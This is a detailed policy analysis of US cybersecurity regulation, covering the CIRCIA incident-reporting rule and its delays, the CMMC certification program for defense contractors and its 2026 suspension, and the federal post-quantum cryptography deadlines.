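Starting in 2003, US-CERT, a federal response team that later became part of CISA, accepted voluntary reports of cyberattacks from anyone. Victims had the same reasons to stay quiet as companies asked to share threat data, so few reports did not necessarily mean few attacks. In 2022 the FBI's internet crime center received 870 ransomware complaints from organizations in critical sectors but none from dams or nuclear sites, which may have had no ransomware attacks or may not have reported them.

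Some companies did have to report cyber incidents. CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), the proposed rule, counts more than three dozen federal reporting requirements. Most apply to one industry or one kind of data, and the reports go to different agencies, so no agency could easily see that one group had attacked both a bank and a hospital. In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a panel Congress created to study cyber defense, recommended a national reporting law.

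The SolarWinds compromise showed that the government could miss a breach of its own agencies for months. In 2020 Russian intelligence hackers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network monitoring program made by the Texas company SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers installed the code, and the hackers used it to break further into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The security firm FireEye found the hackers in its own network and disclosed the breach that December. At a Senate hearing in February 2021, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that threat intelligence is "always about connecting dots" and that the dots were scattered among companies and agencies.

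Ransomware attacks then brought the problem to public attention. One led to the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, and others hit the meat producer JBS and the software company Kaseya, whose products IT contractors use to manage their clients' computers. Senators Gary Peters and Rob Portman introduced a reporting bill in September 2021, but Congress left incident reporting out of that year's defense bill.

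The Senate passed the reporting provisions unanimously on March 1, 2022, five days after Russia invaded Ukraine. Congress put them into a $1.5 trillion spending act, which President Biden signed on March 15 amid concerns about Russian cyber threats, according to the National Law Review. The wave of Russian attacks that officials feared did not reach American infrastructure that spring. The war therefore sped up the law by raising fears of an attack, but the incidents that shaped its text were at least eight months old.

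### How the act works

The U.S. Code sets out the duties, and a later section adds the means of enforcing them:

1. **Incident report.** A covered entity must tell CISA about a covered incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred. CISA cannot set a shorter deadline.
2. **Ransom report.** It must report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it, even if the attack was too minor to count as a covered incident.
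3. **Updates and records.** It must send substantial new information until the incident is over, and keep the relevant data. CISA proposed that companies keep the data for two years.
4. **Request.** If CISA has reason to believe that a company failed to report, for example because of a news story, it can ask the company for information.
5. **Subpoena.** If the company doesn't answer adequately within 72 hours, CISA's director can issue a subpoena.
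6. **Court.** The Attorney General can sue to enforce the subpoena, and a judge can punish a refusal as contempt of court.

The act sets no fine for missing a deadline. A company that hides an attack can expect a request for information from CISA, then a subpoena, and faces contempt only if it defies the subpoena. Agencies can also suspend federal contractors or bar them from new contracts. A company that knowingly files a false report could face criminal charges. According to the U.S. Code, the enforcement steps do not apply to state and local governments. A city that owns a water utility could have a duty to report, but CISA could not subpoena it if it failed to do so.

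Companies that report get protections similar to those for sharing threat indicators under CISA 2015. The U.S. Code exempts the reports from public records laws and bars lawsuits based solely on the act of reporting. Courts can't admit a report as evidence, and regulators generally can't punish a company using information they learned only from its report. These protections cover the report but not the incident, so customers whose data hackers stole can still sue over the theft.

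The protections also give companies a reason to cooperate early. Information that a company sends in answer to CISA's first request gets the same protections as a report. If CISA has to use a subpoena, it can pass what it learns to prosecutors or regulators, who can act on it.

### The definitions Congress left out

Congress set the deadlines in the act but left CISA to write the definitions needed for them to take effect. A covered entity is an organization in one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy or health care, that also "satisfies the definition established by the Director in the final rule". A covered cyber incident is a substantial one that meets criteria in the same rule. Congress told CISA to choose the entities by considering the harm an attack on them could cause, how likely hackers were to target them, and whether an attack could help disrupt critical infrastructure.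 It also set minimum conditions for covered incidents.

The act's reporting duties begin on the dates set in the final rule, which also defines the covered entities and incidents. Without that rule, no one has to report under the act.

Congress gave CISA 24 months to propose a rule and 18 more to finish it. Because the act required a proposal, CISA could not issue an interim final rule like the one Congress had ordered for chemical plants. The act's vague wording about who was covered probably helped it pass, because companies that might have fought a list of covered industries in Congress could expect to argue their case at CISA instead.

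### The April 2024 proposal

CISA published its proposal on April 4, 2024, about three weeks after the deadline. An organization in one of the 16 sectors would be a covered entity if it passed either of two tests:

- **Size.** It is larger than the federal limit for a small business in its industry, which depends on revenue or number of employees.
- **Sector.** It belongs to a listed category, such as hospitals, communications providers or certain defense contractors, whatever its size.

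CISA interpreted the sectors broadly. The food and agriculture sector, for instance, includes restaurants and grocery stores as well as farms. CISA estimated that the rule would cover 316,244 entities, which would send 210,525 reports between 2023 and 2033. It put the cost at $2.6 billion, of which industry would pay $1.4 billion, or about $4,400 per entity over the whole period. Companies would spend the most on reading and understanding the rule, less on keeping records, and less still on writing the reports.

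An incident would be substantial if it actually had at least one of four effects. The examples come from the proposal, which warns that each case depends on its facts:

| Effect | Would usually count | Would usually not count |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial loss of secrecy, accuracy or availability of data or systems | An intruder has lasting access to the network | The public website is down for a few minutes |
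| Serious impact on safety or resilience | A hazardous chemical release becomes noticeably more likely | A firewall stops the attack before it does harm |
| Disruption of business or industrial operations | Ransomware locks a company out of its control system | A business system is briefly unavailable |
| Unauthorized access through a supplier | Hackers get in through a tampered software update | Hackers exploit a flaw in the company's own code and do little damage |

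The last row is a response to SolarWinds and Kaseya. A company that had installed the compromised Orion update might have seen no damage, so a rule based only on damage would have missed many victims. CISA proposed that any intrusion through a supplier should count, however small its effect on the company.

For example, a trucking company that earns $50 million a year would be a covered entity, because trucking is part of the transportation sector and the small business limit for most trucking firms was $34 million when CISA made the proposal. If its managers conclude at noon on Monday that ransomware has locked the dispatch system and stopped deliveries, they have until noon on Thursday to report the attack. If they pay the ransom at 5 p.m. on Tuesday, they must report the payment by 5 p.m. on Wednesday, and a single report by then can cover both the attack and the payment.

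A rival with revenue of $20 million that suffered the same attack would not have to report it to CISA, unless the company fell into a listed category. If it hauled freight for the military under a contract that already required it to report cyber incidents, for example, its size would not matter. A law firm with revenue of $1 billion would normally be outside the rule, because CISA doesn't consider law firms part of any critical sector.

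### Scope, burden and overlap

Many companies thought the proposal covered far too many organizations. Some had asked CISA to limit the rule to owners of critical infrastructure, or to some of them. CISA replied that Congress had used the broader phrase "an entity in a critical infrastructure sector", and that it needed reports from many kinds of organization to spot trends. It defended the size test partly with Verizon's 2022 data, in which companies with more than 1,000 employees accounted for almost a quarter of the incidents where the victim's size was known. Such companies are about one in a thousand American employers.

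The legal argument seems sound to me, but the size test is a crude measure of importance. It would cover a large restaurant chain but leave out a small software firm whose product runs in hundreds of power plants, unless the firm met a sector test.

Others warned that CISA would receive more reports than it could handle. The agency answered that modern tools could process large volumes and that it worried more about receiving too few. If reporting had started in 2026, as CISA then expected, the agency would have received about 70 reports a day by its own estimate. That seems manageable for a well-staffed agency, although the act also requires CISA to review each report immediately and share it with other agencies within 24 hours.

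Commenters also wanted companies to report only attacks on critical systems. CISA refused, with good reason. When power companies and pipeline operators could decide for themselves which systems were critical, many decided they had none. The Colonial attack also hit business computers rather than the pipeline's controls, so a narrower rule might have missed the best-known case.

The complaint about overlap is harder to answer. In Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, which covers CISA's 2026 public meetings on the rule, a consultant points out that one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. Cooley's *CISA opens notice and comment process on CIRCIA draft regulations* lists the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Federal Trade Commission and the Defense Department among the agencies with their own rules. Starks's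 *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* (2026) describes forthcoming contractor rules that would require another 72-hour report.

The act partly addresses duplicate reporting. A company can skip the CISA report if it must send another agency a similar one on a similar schedule, but only once CISA and that agency have an agreement to share reports. CISA can't change or cancel other agencies' rules, so the reduction in duplication depends on how many agencies sign these agreements. In September 2026 the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

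### Missed deadlines

CISA extended the public comment deadline from June 3 to July 3, 2024 (Covington, *CISA proposes rules for critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting*, 2024). The final rule was due by October 4, 2025, and the law firm Venable (2024) reported that CISA expected it to take effect in early 2026. CISA missed the October deadline and then a target of May 2026. In July the government set a new target of September (Poireault, *US*, 2026).

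The government-wide shutdown that began on October 1, 2025 can't explain the first missed deadline, because CISA had not yet sent the rule to the White House for review, which alone can take 90 days. A shutdown at the Department of Homeland Security better explains some of the later delay. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reports that the department's shutdown caused scheduling problems.

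CISA also lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025. The losses probably slowed the rule, though nobody has shown by how much, and its size and the volume of objections would have slowed a fully staffed agency too. The cuts may matter more once reports start to arrive, because almost half of the rule's estimated cost is for the people and technology the government needs to receive and analyze them. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* that in September 2026 the agency was preparing to hire about 250 people to rebuild its core teams.

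CISA sent the final CIRCIA rule to the White House on October 1, 2026, and it was still pending on November 10 (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). The text is not public, but a smaller rule seems likely because many comments called for a narrower scope and a lighter burden, according to the agency summary quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *CISA Sends CIRCIA Reporting Final Rule to OMB* (2026). Companies can still lobby the reviewers, and the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* urged readers to request meetings quickly.

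If the review takes the full 90 days and CISA publishes the rule at once, the 60-day wait for major rules would end around March 1, 2027. The first duty would then begin almost five years after the statute, compared with 22 months for the grid standards.

### Voluntary in practice

Until then, most private companies report to CISA only if they want to. Pipeline operators are an exception because TSA used its own authority in 2021 to require them to report. On November 9, 2026, CISA released a more detailed reporting form and encouraged companies to use it.

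The utilities that hackers attacked in July 2026 therefore had no duty under CIRCIA to report anything. Even the proposed rule would not have covered some of them, such as the one in Braham, Minnesota, because its test for water systems included only those serving more than 3,300 people.

A mandatory law can stay voluntary in practice for years if the statute leaves it to an agency to decide who must comply and from when. The agency may be short of staff and under pressure to regulate less, and missing its deadline has no automatic consequence. Congress could have made a basic duty take effect if CISA was late, for instance for companies that already answered to a federal security regulator, but it did not. Someone could sue CISA for unreasonable delay, but the companies with the most at stake benefit from waiting.

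### Record of dates

| | Cyber incident reporting |
|---|---|
| Voluntary program began | 2003 (reports to US-CERT) |
| Statute first covered it | March 15, 2022 (CIRCIA) |
| First enforceable duty | None under CIRCIA; May 28, 2021 for pipeline operators, under TSA's directive |
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary for most companies; the final rule reached the White House on October 1, 2026 and was still pending on November 10 |

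## Cybersecurity rules for defense contractors

The Defense Department buys from about 200,000 companies, and many of them keep sensitive military information on their own computers. Since 2013, contract clauses have required suppliers to protect that information and report breaches. These duties apply as soon as a company signs, so the department did not need the economy-wide definition of covered entities that has delayed CIRCIA. Getting companies to prove that they comply has been much harder. The department spent six years building a system of outside inspections, then suspended it in July 2026, four months before the inspections were due to become a general requirement.

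### From threat sharing to a contract clause

In 2007 the Department of Defense began working with selected defense companies to protect sensitive information, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). The department warned the companies about hackers, and the companies reported intrusions into their networks. In 2012 the department opened this voluntary program to other companies with security clearances. Companies that didn't join did not receive the warnings but could still win contracts.

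In January 2013 Congress told the Defense Department to make contractors with security clearances report breaches. That November the department added a contract clause requiring suppliers to protect certain technical data and to report cyber incidents affecting it within 72 hours. It later widened the clause to cover controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified government information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy protects. The design of a weapon part is a typical example.

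The widened clause requires companies to follow NIST Special Publication 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. These include rules on who can log in, how the company finds software flaws and what it does after an attack. The clause also applies to subcontractors that handle the information. Companies had until the end of 2017 to comply.

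The department relied on self-attestation. By bidding for a contract, a company in effect declared that it would meet the requirements, and normally nobody checked. From November 2020 many companies also had to score themselves on a scale from −203 to 110 and send the department the result.

### What the audits found

In June 2018 the *Washington Post* reported that Chinese government hackers had stolen submarine warfare data from a Navy contractor. The Secretary of Defense asked the department's inspector general to check whether contractors were protecting CUI. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. It excluded 17 because their contracts had expired, they held no CUI, or they kept it on government systems. It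 assessed the other nine and revisited a tenth contractor from an earlier audit.

The deficiencies auditors found at the nine contractors included weak passwords, failure to use multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and known software flaws that companies had not fixed. In a separate case, classified information sat unprotected on a commercial cloud service and a webmail server for almost two years. Contractors reported 248 security incidents between March 2015 and June 2018.

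The auditors examined only nine companies and did not choose them at random, so the sample can't show how common these failures were. Their findings about the department don't depend on the sample, though. Its contracting offices had no process for checking a company's security before awarding a contract and did not always know which contracts involved CUI, so the department could not have known whether self-attestation worked.

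Later reviews found similar problems. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, reports that the inspector general examined ten research contractors in 2022 and found that all of them violated the NIST standards. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) listed missing multifactor authentication among the most common failures, four years after the first audit reported it. The 2023 report also drew on fraud investigations, which start from suspicion and so tend to find the worst companies.

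### False attestations and the False Claims Act

A company that lies about its security can be liable under the False Claims Act, a Civil War law against cheating the government. Liability arises in four steps:

1. The contract makes the security requirements a condition of the work.
2. The company states that it meets them, for example in its score.
3. The company sends invoices. An invoice can count as a false claim if the company knew its statement was untrue, or recklessly ignored the truth, and the statement mattered to the government's decision to pay.
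4. The government can sue for three times its losses plus a penalty for each false claim. An employee who knows about the lie can also sue on the government's behalf and keep a share.

Holland & Knight's *Department of Defense Issues Report Critical of Contractor Cybersecurity Compliance* gave the maximum penalty as $27,018 per claim when the 2023 report came out. At that rate, a supplier that sent 36 monthly invoices under a false attestation could owe up to $972,648 in penalties, plus any damages.

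MORSE Corp, a Massachusetts defense contractor, agreed in 2025 to pay $4.6 million. According to the Justice Department, the company gave itself a cybersecurity score of 104 in January 2021. A consultant told it in July 2022 that the true score was −142, but it did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. *Update on the CMMC Pause*, by the security firm Hive Systems, notes that liability comes from the false certification, whether or not a breach occurs.

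The threat of such cases gives executives a good reason to check that what they sign is true. But it usually takes an insider to expose a false claim, and a company that honestly misjudges its own security has not committed fraud. A lawsuit also comes after the government has given the company its data, and the department wanted to know whether a company was secure before sharing data with it.

### The first certification program

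In December 2019 Congress told the Defense Department to develop a consistent framework for contractor cybersecurity. The department was already working on one, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), and put it into an interim rule that took effect on November 30, 2020. The first version had five levels, added requirements beyond NIST's list and made every company pay for an outside assessment, even if it handled only low-sensitivity information such as delivery schedules.

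Companies objected to the complexity, the number of requirements and above all the cost of the assessments. Small businesses make up roughly three-quarters of the department's suppliers, so the department could not easily dismiss the objections. In November 2021 it announced a simpler version with three levels and more self-assessment. GAO reported at the time that the department would suspend its pilot and start a new rulemaking.

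The new version took four years to reach contracts because it needed two regulations. According to the Federal Register (2025), in December 2023 the department proposed the rule that created the program, and it finished that rule in October 2024. A separate rule, which put the program into contract clauses, came out on September 10, 2025 and took effect on November 10. As with TSA's pipeline directives, officials had issued the first version without first seeking public comment and then had to rewrite it.

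### How CMMC works

The type of information a company handles sets its level:

| Level | Information | Requirements | Who assesses the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information, meaning nonpublic information that a company receives or produces under a contract | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | The company every three years or, if the CUI is defense related, an accredited outside firm every three years |
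| 3 | CUI for critical programs | 134 | Government assessors, every three years |

The department's program office decides which level a contract needs, and the contracting officer states it when inviting bids. A bidder must reach that level by the time of the award. Companies at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply.

For example, a machine shop that makes brackets for an Army truck needs Level 1 if it receives only an order and a delivery schedule. If the Army sends it a controlled drawing of the bracket, it needs Level 2, and an outside firm would have to interview its staff, read its records and test its controls. If the shop makes a part for a critical missile program, it might need Level 3.

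This design depends on the government labeling its information correctly, which often doesn't happen. The 2019 audit found that contracting offices had no process for marking documents that contained CUI. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that companies were still complaining about inconsistent marking seven years later. A supplier that can't tell whether a drawing is CUI doesn't know whether it must meet 15 requirements or 110.

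The department planned to introduce the program in four phases, each beginning on or around November 10:

- **Phase I, 2025.** Self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2 begin to appear as conditions in new contracts.
- **Phase II, 2026.** Many companies with CUI need an outside assessment before they can win a contract.
- **Phase III, 2027.** Level 3 assessments begin.
- **Phase IV, 2028.** The program applies to all covered contracts.

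### Costs and the shortage of assessors

The department estimated that a first outside assessment at Level 2 would cost a small company about $102,000, including roughly $31,000 for the assessment firm. Most of the rest is the company's own time and paperwork. The Small Business Administration's figure is about $593,800 per small firm. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) describes that as the cost of certification, but CSIS treats it as the total cost, including new equipment and security staff.

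The estimates differ mostly because they count different things. The Department of War's *CMMC FAQs* (the Defense Department now uses that name) excludes the cost of meeting existing contract requirements, because suppliers with CUI already had to meet them. I think this is right for a company that has held such contracts for years. If certification would cost it half a million dollars, it should have spent most of that by 2017, and its complaint about the cost is some evidence that self-attestation had failed.

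The argument is weaker for newcomers. A company seeking its first defense contract may have to pay for the controls and the assessment before it earns anything, while established suppliers can spread these costs over existing work. Large contractors have also pressed subcontractors that don't currently need CUI to meet Level 2, in case they need it later. A supplier with a fixed-price contract can recover the expense only by raising its price in future bids.

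There were also too few assessors. By December 2025 the program had 92 authorized assessment firms and 633 certified assessors. The department had estimated that about 76,600 companies would eventually need an outside assessment. Because certificates last three years, each firm would have had to complete about 280 assessments a year, or more than five a week. More firms were on the way, but experts quoted in Host (2026), *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, thought the program needed thousands.

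GAO warned in March 2026 that the department had no documented plan for this. Officials said they could issue waivers, but GAO pointed out that frequent waivers would undermine the purpose of checking. Authorizing assessment firms faster was also risky, because the DoD Office of Inspector General had found in January 2025 that the authorization process needed better quality checks.

### The July 2026 suspension

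On July 13, 2026, the Department of War suspended Phase II and all later milestones. Its announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), blamed compliance costs for driving innovative companies out of defense work. Contracting officers had to remove requirements for outside and government assessments from current solicitations and existing contracts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). Phase I and the older clause remain in force. The department said it would also carry out some assessments itself.

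Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, argued that an assessment captures a single moment while threats change constantly, and that CMMC left out factory machinery. Both points are fair, but neither is a reason to prefer self-assessment, which is just as infrequent and covers the same requirements. Davies also said that more than half of the over 1,100 responses to a public request for views supported the pause, but many of the respondents would have had to pay for assessments.

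The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessment firms, replied that the department had already tried self-attestation and it had failed. The Cyber AB has an obvious interest in outside assessments, but the audits support its claim. Federal News Network obtained internal summaries of 997 responses, and Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* reports that companies often complained about software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty over what to protect. Some also named assessment fees, but much of the burden would remain without those fees.

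Many companies are continuing their certification efforts despite the pause. In a survey covered by MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*, most respondents either had Level 2 certification or were still working toward it. The survey came from Redspin, which sells assessments, so its respondents were probably more committed than most companies. Ramish and Prince (2026) warn in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* that the suspension could increase companies' exposure to fraud claims. This seems plausible, since a company must still affirm its compliance every year but may have no outside assessor to catch its mistakes first.

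The department planned a 60-day review. In late October its task force was still considering options, which Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) described as short- and medium-term steps. They included clearer marking of CUI, credit for work done under other security frameworks, and a narrower restart of Phase II. The department had not approved any of them or set a new date.

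### How far a buyer's power reaches

The Defense Department needed very little new legislation to make its voluntary program binding. It relied mostly on its general power to set contract terms, and the two acts of Congress were brief instructions to the department. There was no fight over which industries to regulate, and no state could argue, as three did against EPA, that the agency lacked authority to regulate.

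The government is now extending the method to other agencies' suppliers. Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*, reported in October that a rule covering CUI across most of the government could be final as early as the end of the year. It would apply NIST 800-171 to many more contractors and expose those that break it to liability under the False Claims Act. A January 2025 draft gave companies eight hours to report an incident, and the current draft gives them 72. The Aerospace Industries Association asked for 30 days. But purchasing rules can be slow, and this one goes back to a 2010 executive order. The government is also using its purchasing power to move suppliers to quantum-resistant encryption.

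These rules did not bind the water utilities that hackers attacked in 2026, unless those utilities sold to the government. Suppliers with plenty of other customers can also stop selling to the department, and the main reason the department gave for the suspension was its fear of losing such firms. A buyer can therefore impose a duty only to the extent that it can do without the sellers who refuse.

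Contract duties are also easy to withdraw. The chemical security program ended because it had an expiry date and a Senate vote was blocked, but Davies suspended outside assessments with a memorandum that took effect the day it was issued.

### Record of dates

| | Security requirements | Proof of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary program began | 2007 | None |
| Statute first covered it | January 2, 2013 (breach reports from contractors with clearances) | December 20, 2019 (framework for contractor cybersecurity) |
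| First enforceable duty | November 18, 2013 (first clause); NIST 800-171 in full by December 31, 2017 | November 30, 2020 (self-assessed scores); November 10, 2025 (CMMC Phase I) |
| Status in December 2026 | In force; a wider rule for other agencies' contractors was near completion in October | Self-assessment in force; general outside assessment suspended since July 13, 2026 |

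## Post-quantum cryptography mandates

Nobody is known to have built a quantum computer that can break the encryption on an ordinary bank website, but the government has set dates by which its own agencies must replace that encryption, beginning with the end of 2030. The rules for power companies, chemical plants and pipelines all followed an attack or failure, while these mandates are based only on a forecast. So far they bind federal agencies but have hardly bound private companies.

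### Why data stolen now is at risk

Two computers that have never communicated can agree on a secret key over an open network because some mathematical problems are easy in one direction and very hard in the other. RSA, one of the most common methods, relies on multiplication. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easy, but finding 53 and 61 from 3,233 is slower. RSA commonly uses 617-digit numbers, which no ordinary computer could factor in a useful time. Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main family, relies on a different one-way problem. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could solve both problems quickly, although it would have to be much larger and more reliable than today's machines.

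These public-key methods are used for key establishment and digital signatures. In key establishment, two parties, such as a browser and a bank, agree on a secret key and then use it to encrypt their traffic with a different method, which quantum computers threaten much less. A digital signature proves that a message or software update came from the right sender and has not been changed.

An attacker can record encrypted traffic today, including the exchange that set up the key, and a later quantum computer could recover the key and decrypt the rest. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) cites NIST for the usual name of this tactic, "harvest now, decrypt later". Signatures are less urgent because forging one later doesn't give an attacker access to a conversation that has already ended.

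Agencies have to replace their encryption well before a quantum computer can break it. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed this as an inequality, in which data is at risk when *x* + *y* > *z*. Here *x* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* is the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and *z* is the number of years until such a computer exists. An agency that must keep personnel files secret for 25 years and needs 5 years to change its systems is already late if the computer is 20 years away.

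Nobody knows when a quantum computer will be able to break current encryption. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a memo from the head of the White House budget office, says one may exist within the next decade. Microsoft and other companies have warned that it could come within five years, according to *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026). Waiting for an incident before making a rule would be a poor approach, because victims might never learn that someone had decrypted their data, and the rule could not protect copies that thieves already had.

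### From an open competition to a statute

In December 2016 NIST asked cryptographers anywhere in the world to propose replacements. It evaluated 82 submissions, which outside researchers also tried to break, and on August 13, 2024 it published three standards:

- **ML-KEM**, for key establishment, which relies on problems about lattices, or regular grids of points in many dimensions.
- **ML-DSA**, for signatures, which also relies on lattices.
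- **SLH-DSA**, a slower signature method based on different mathematics, as a fallback if lattices prove weak.

Participation in the competition was voluntary. Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography* describes the finished standards as mandatory for federal systems and recommended for everyone else. That mandate meant that agencies adopting quantum-resistant encryption had to use NIST's methods, but they could also keep using RSA, which NIST still approved. A requirement to replace existing encryption had to come from elsewhere.

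*The Complete US Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Regulatory Framework in 2026*, a guide by a consultant who advises security chiefs, sets out the official steps. None of them put a duty on private companies in general:

| Instrument | Date | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Memorandum 10 | May 4, 2022 | Federal agencies | Yearly lists of vulnerable systems, and as much reduction of the risk as feasible by 2035 |
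| NSA algorithm suite (CNSA 2.0) | September 7, 2022 | Agencies that run national security systems, and their suppliers through purchasing rules | New algorithms by staggered dates, the last in 2033 |
| Quantum Computing Cybersecurity Preparedness Act | December 21, 2022 | The budget office and federal agencies, except for national security systems | Inventories, guidance on migration, and yearly reports to Congress |
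| NIST's three standards | August 13, 2024 | Federal agencies, except for national security systems | The approved methods, for agencies that migrate |

The NSA's timetable for national security systems, which handle intelligence, military command, weapons and similar work, is the strictest and will affect companies soonest. Anything agencies buy for these systems from January 1, 2027 must support the NSA's chosen algorithms, and by the end of 2030 agencies must phase out equipment that can't. Companies must therefore meet these dates to sell network equipment to the military.

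The 2022 act met very little opposition in Congress. The House passed it 420 to 3, and the Senate approved it by unanimous consent, a procedure that one senator's objection blocked for chemical plants in 2023. The Senate acted on December 8, the House agreed to the final text on December 13, and President Biden signed it on December 21, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Quantum Computing Cybersecurity Preparedness Act*. The process took eight months from introduction to signature.

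The forecast was persuasive, but I think the act passed easily mainly because, like CISA 2015, it cost companies nothing. Chemical makers and water utilities had lobbyists who could explain what a rule would cost their members. This act's costs fell on agencies, which can't lobby Congress in the same way, and technology firms could expect future sales from it. So the vote is good evidence that Congress will act on a forecast when the government pays, but weak evidence that it would bind an industry on the same grounds.

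### The 2025 orders

On January 16, 2025, four days before leaving office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14144, which tried to use federal purchasing to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography. The order directed CISA to publish a list of product categories in which quantum-resistant products were widely available. Within 90 days of a category being listed, agencies would have to require quantum-resistant encryption when inviting bids for those products. Agencies also had to adopt the new key establishment methods, alone or combined with old ones, as soon as practicable.

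President Trump narrowed the order on June 6, 2025, with Executive Order 14306, which removed the purchasing requirement and the instruction to adopt the new methods as soon as practicable. It kept the product list and a 2030 deadline for agencies to support TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that secures web connections. *From Mandate to Maybe*, a post on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, criticized the change for turning requirements into recommendations and giving vendors mixed signals.

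Narrowing the federal purchasing requirement probably did less practical harm than it appeared to. Agencies may buy only encryption products that NIST has tested and validated, and *Trump Signs PQC Executive Order 14412 with Hard 2030 and 2031 Deadlines* (2026) reports that NIST had tested its first quantum-resistant module only shortly before January 2026. A strict purchasing rule in 2025 would have required agencies to demand products that almost nobody could yet sell them. The narrowing did more harm to vendors' planning, since companies deciding how much to invest had seen a federal requirement disappear within five months.

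The requirement survived only in the Agriculture Department, which revised its purchasing rules in September 2025 to demand quantum-resistant products in every category on CISA's list. CISA published the list on January 23, 2026, almost eight weeks after its deadline, so no company could have lost a federal sale under this rule before then.

### The budget office's missed deadline

The 2022 act required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to issue guidance on migration within a year of NIST's standards, or by about August 13, 2025. OMB circulated a draft in July 2025 but did not issue it. Vought wrote that his memo of June 24, 2026, fulfills the act's requirement, which makes the guidance more than ten months late.

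The statutory deadline mattered little. The act set a date for OMB, which answers to the president, and attached no consequence to missing it. CISA has had the same freedom to miss the deadline for its incident reporting rule. President Trump's June 2026 order gave OMB 90 days to issue guidance, and OMB issued it in two days, presumably because officials had written the two documents together. The president's deadline worked better on OMB than Congress's did, although the president can withdraw his more easily.

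### The June 2026 order

President Trump signed the order, number 14412 in the Federal Register, on June 22, 2026. Some early coverage, such as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration*, called it 14409, the number of the order on frontier AI models.

The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), the order's full text, sets two deadlines for agencies:

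1. **December 31, 2030.** They must use quantum-resistant key establishment.
2. **December 31, 2031.** They must use quantum-resistant digital signatures.

Key establishment comes first because of harvesting. Signatures also take longer to replace, since they depend on chains of certificates that many organizations share.

The deadlines cover high impact systems and high value assets. The failure or exposure of a high impact system could cause severe or catastrophic harm. A high value asset is information or a system that an agency has designated as especially important under an earlier OMB memo. The order excludes national security systems, which follow the NSA's timetable.

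For example, an agency might keep background investigation files on a system it has designated a high value asset. By the end of 2030, connections to that system would have to establish keys using ML-KEM or another approved method, and by the end of 2031 the system's certificates would need quantum-resistant signatures. The agency could wait until 2035 to upgrade its public website if the site holds nothing sensitive.

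Agencies have some say over how much the deadlines cover. The law firm Wiley's *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* notes that the earlier memo gives them flexibility in designating high value assets. Power companies used similar freedom to decide that they had no critical assets. The risk of agencies doing the same seems lower, because they made most of these designations for other purposes, before a costly deadline depended on them. The deadline still gives an agency that is short of money a reason not to designate more assets.

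Vought's memo partly makes up for this. Agencies must also give priority to any other system that holds highly sensitive data or that a quantum computer would be especially likely to compromise, including systems whose data will still be sensitive in 2030. The memo sets out five phases:

| Phase | Years | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2026–2027 | Find vulnerable systems, assess risks and plan |
| 2 | 2027–2028 | Run pilots and migrate some priority systems |
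| 3 | 2028–2030 | Finish key establishment on priority systems |
| 4 | 2031 | Finish signatures on priority systems |
| 5 | By 2035 | Migrate the remaining systems, depending on risk and available products |

Each agency had to send its plan to OMB and the National Cyber Director by October 22, 2026. But CISA has until March 2027 to publish guidance on the minimum contents of a "cryptographic bill of materials", a list of the encryption inside a product. Agencies therefore had to plan their inventories before they knew what a standard inventory would contain, and some will have to redo part of the work.

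The order leaves contractors' obligations to a future rule. It tells the council that writes the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the general rulebook for federal purchasing, to propose one within 180 days, by December 19, 2026. The rule would require "covered contractors" to follow NIST's encryption standards, including the quantum-resistant ones, by December 31, 2030. The order does not define a covered contractor or set a date for a final rule. The council had not published the proposal by September 20.

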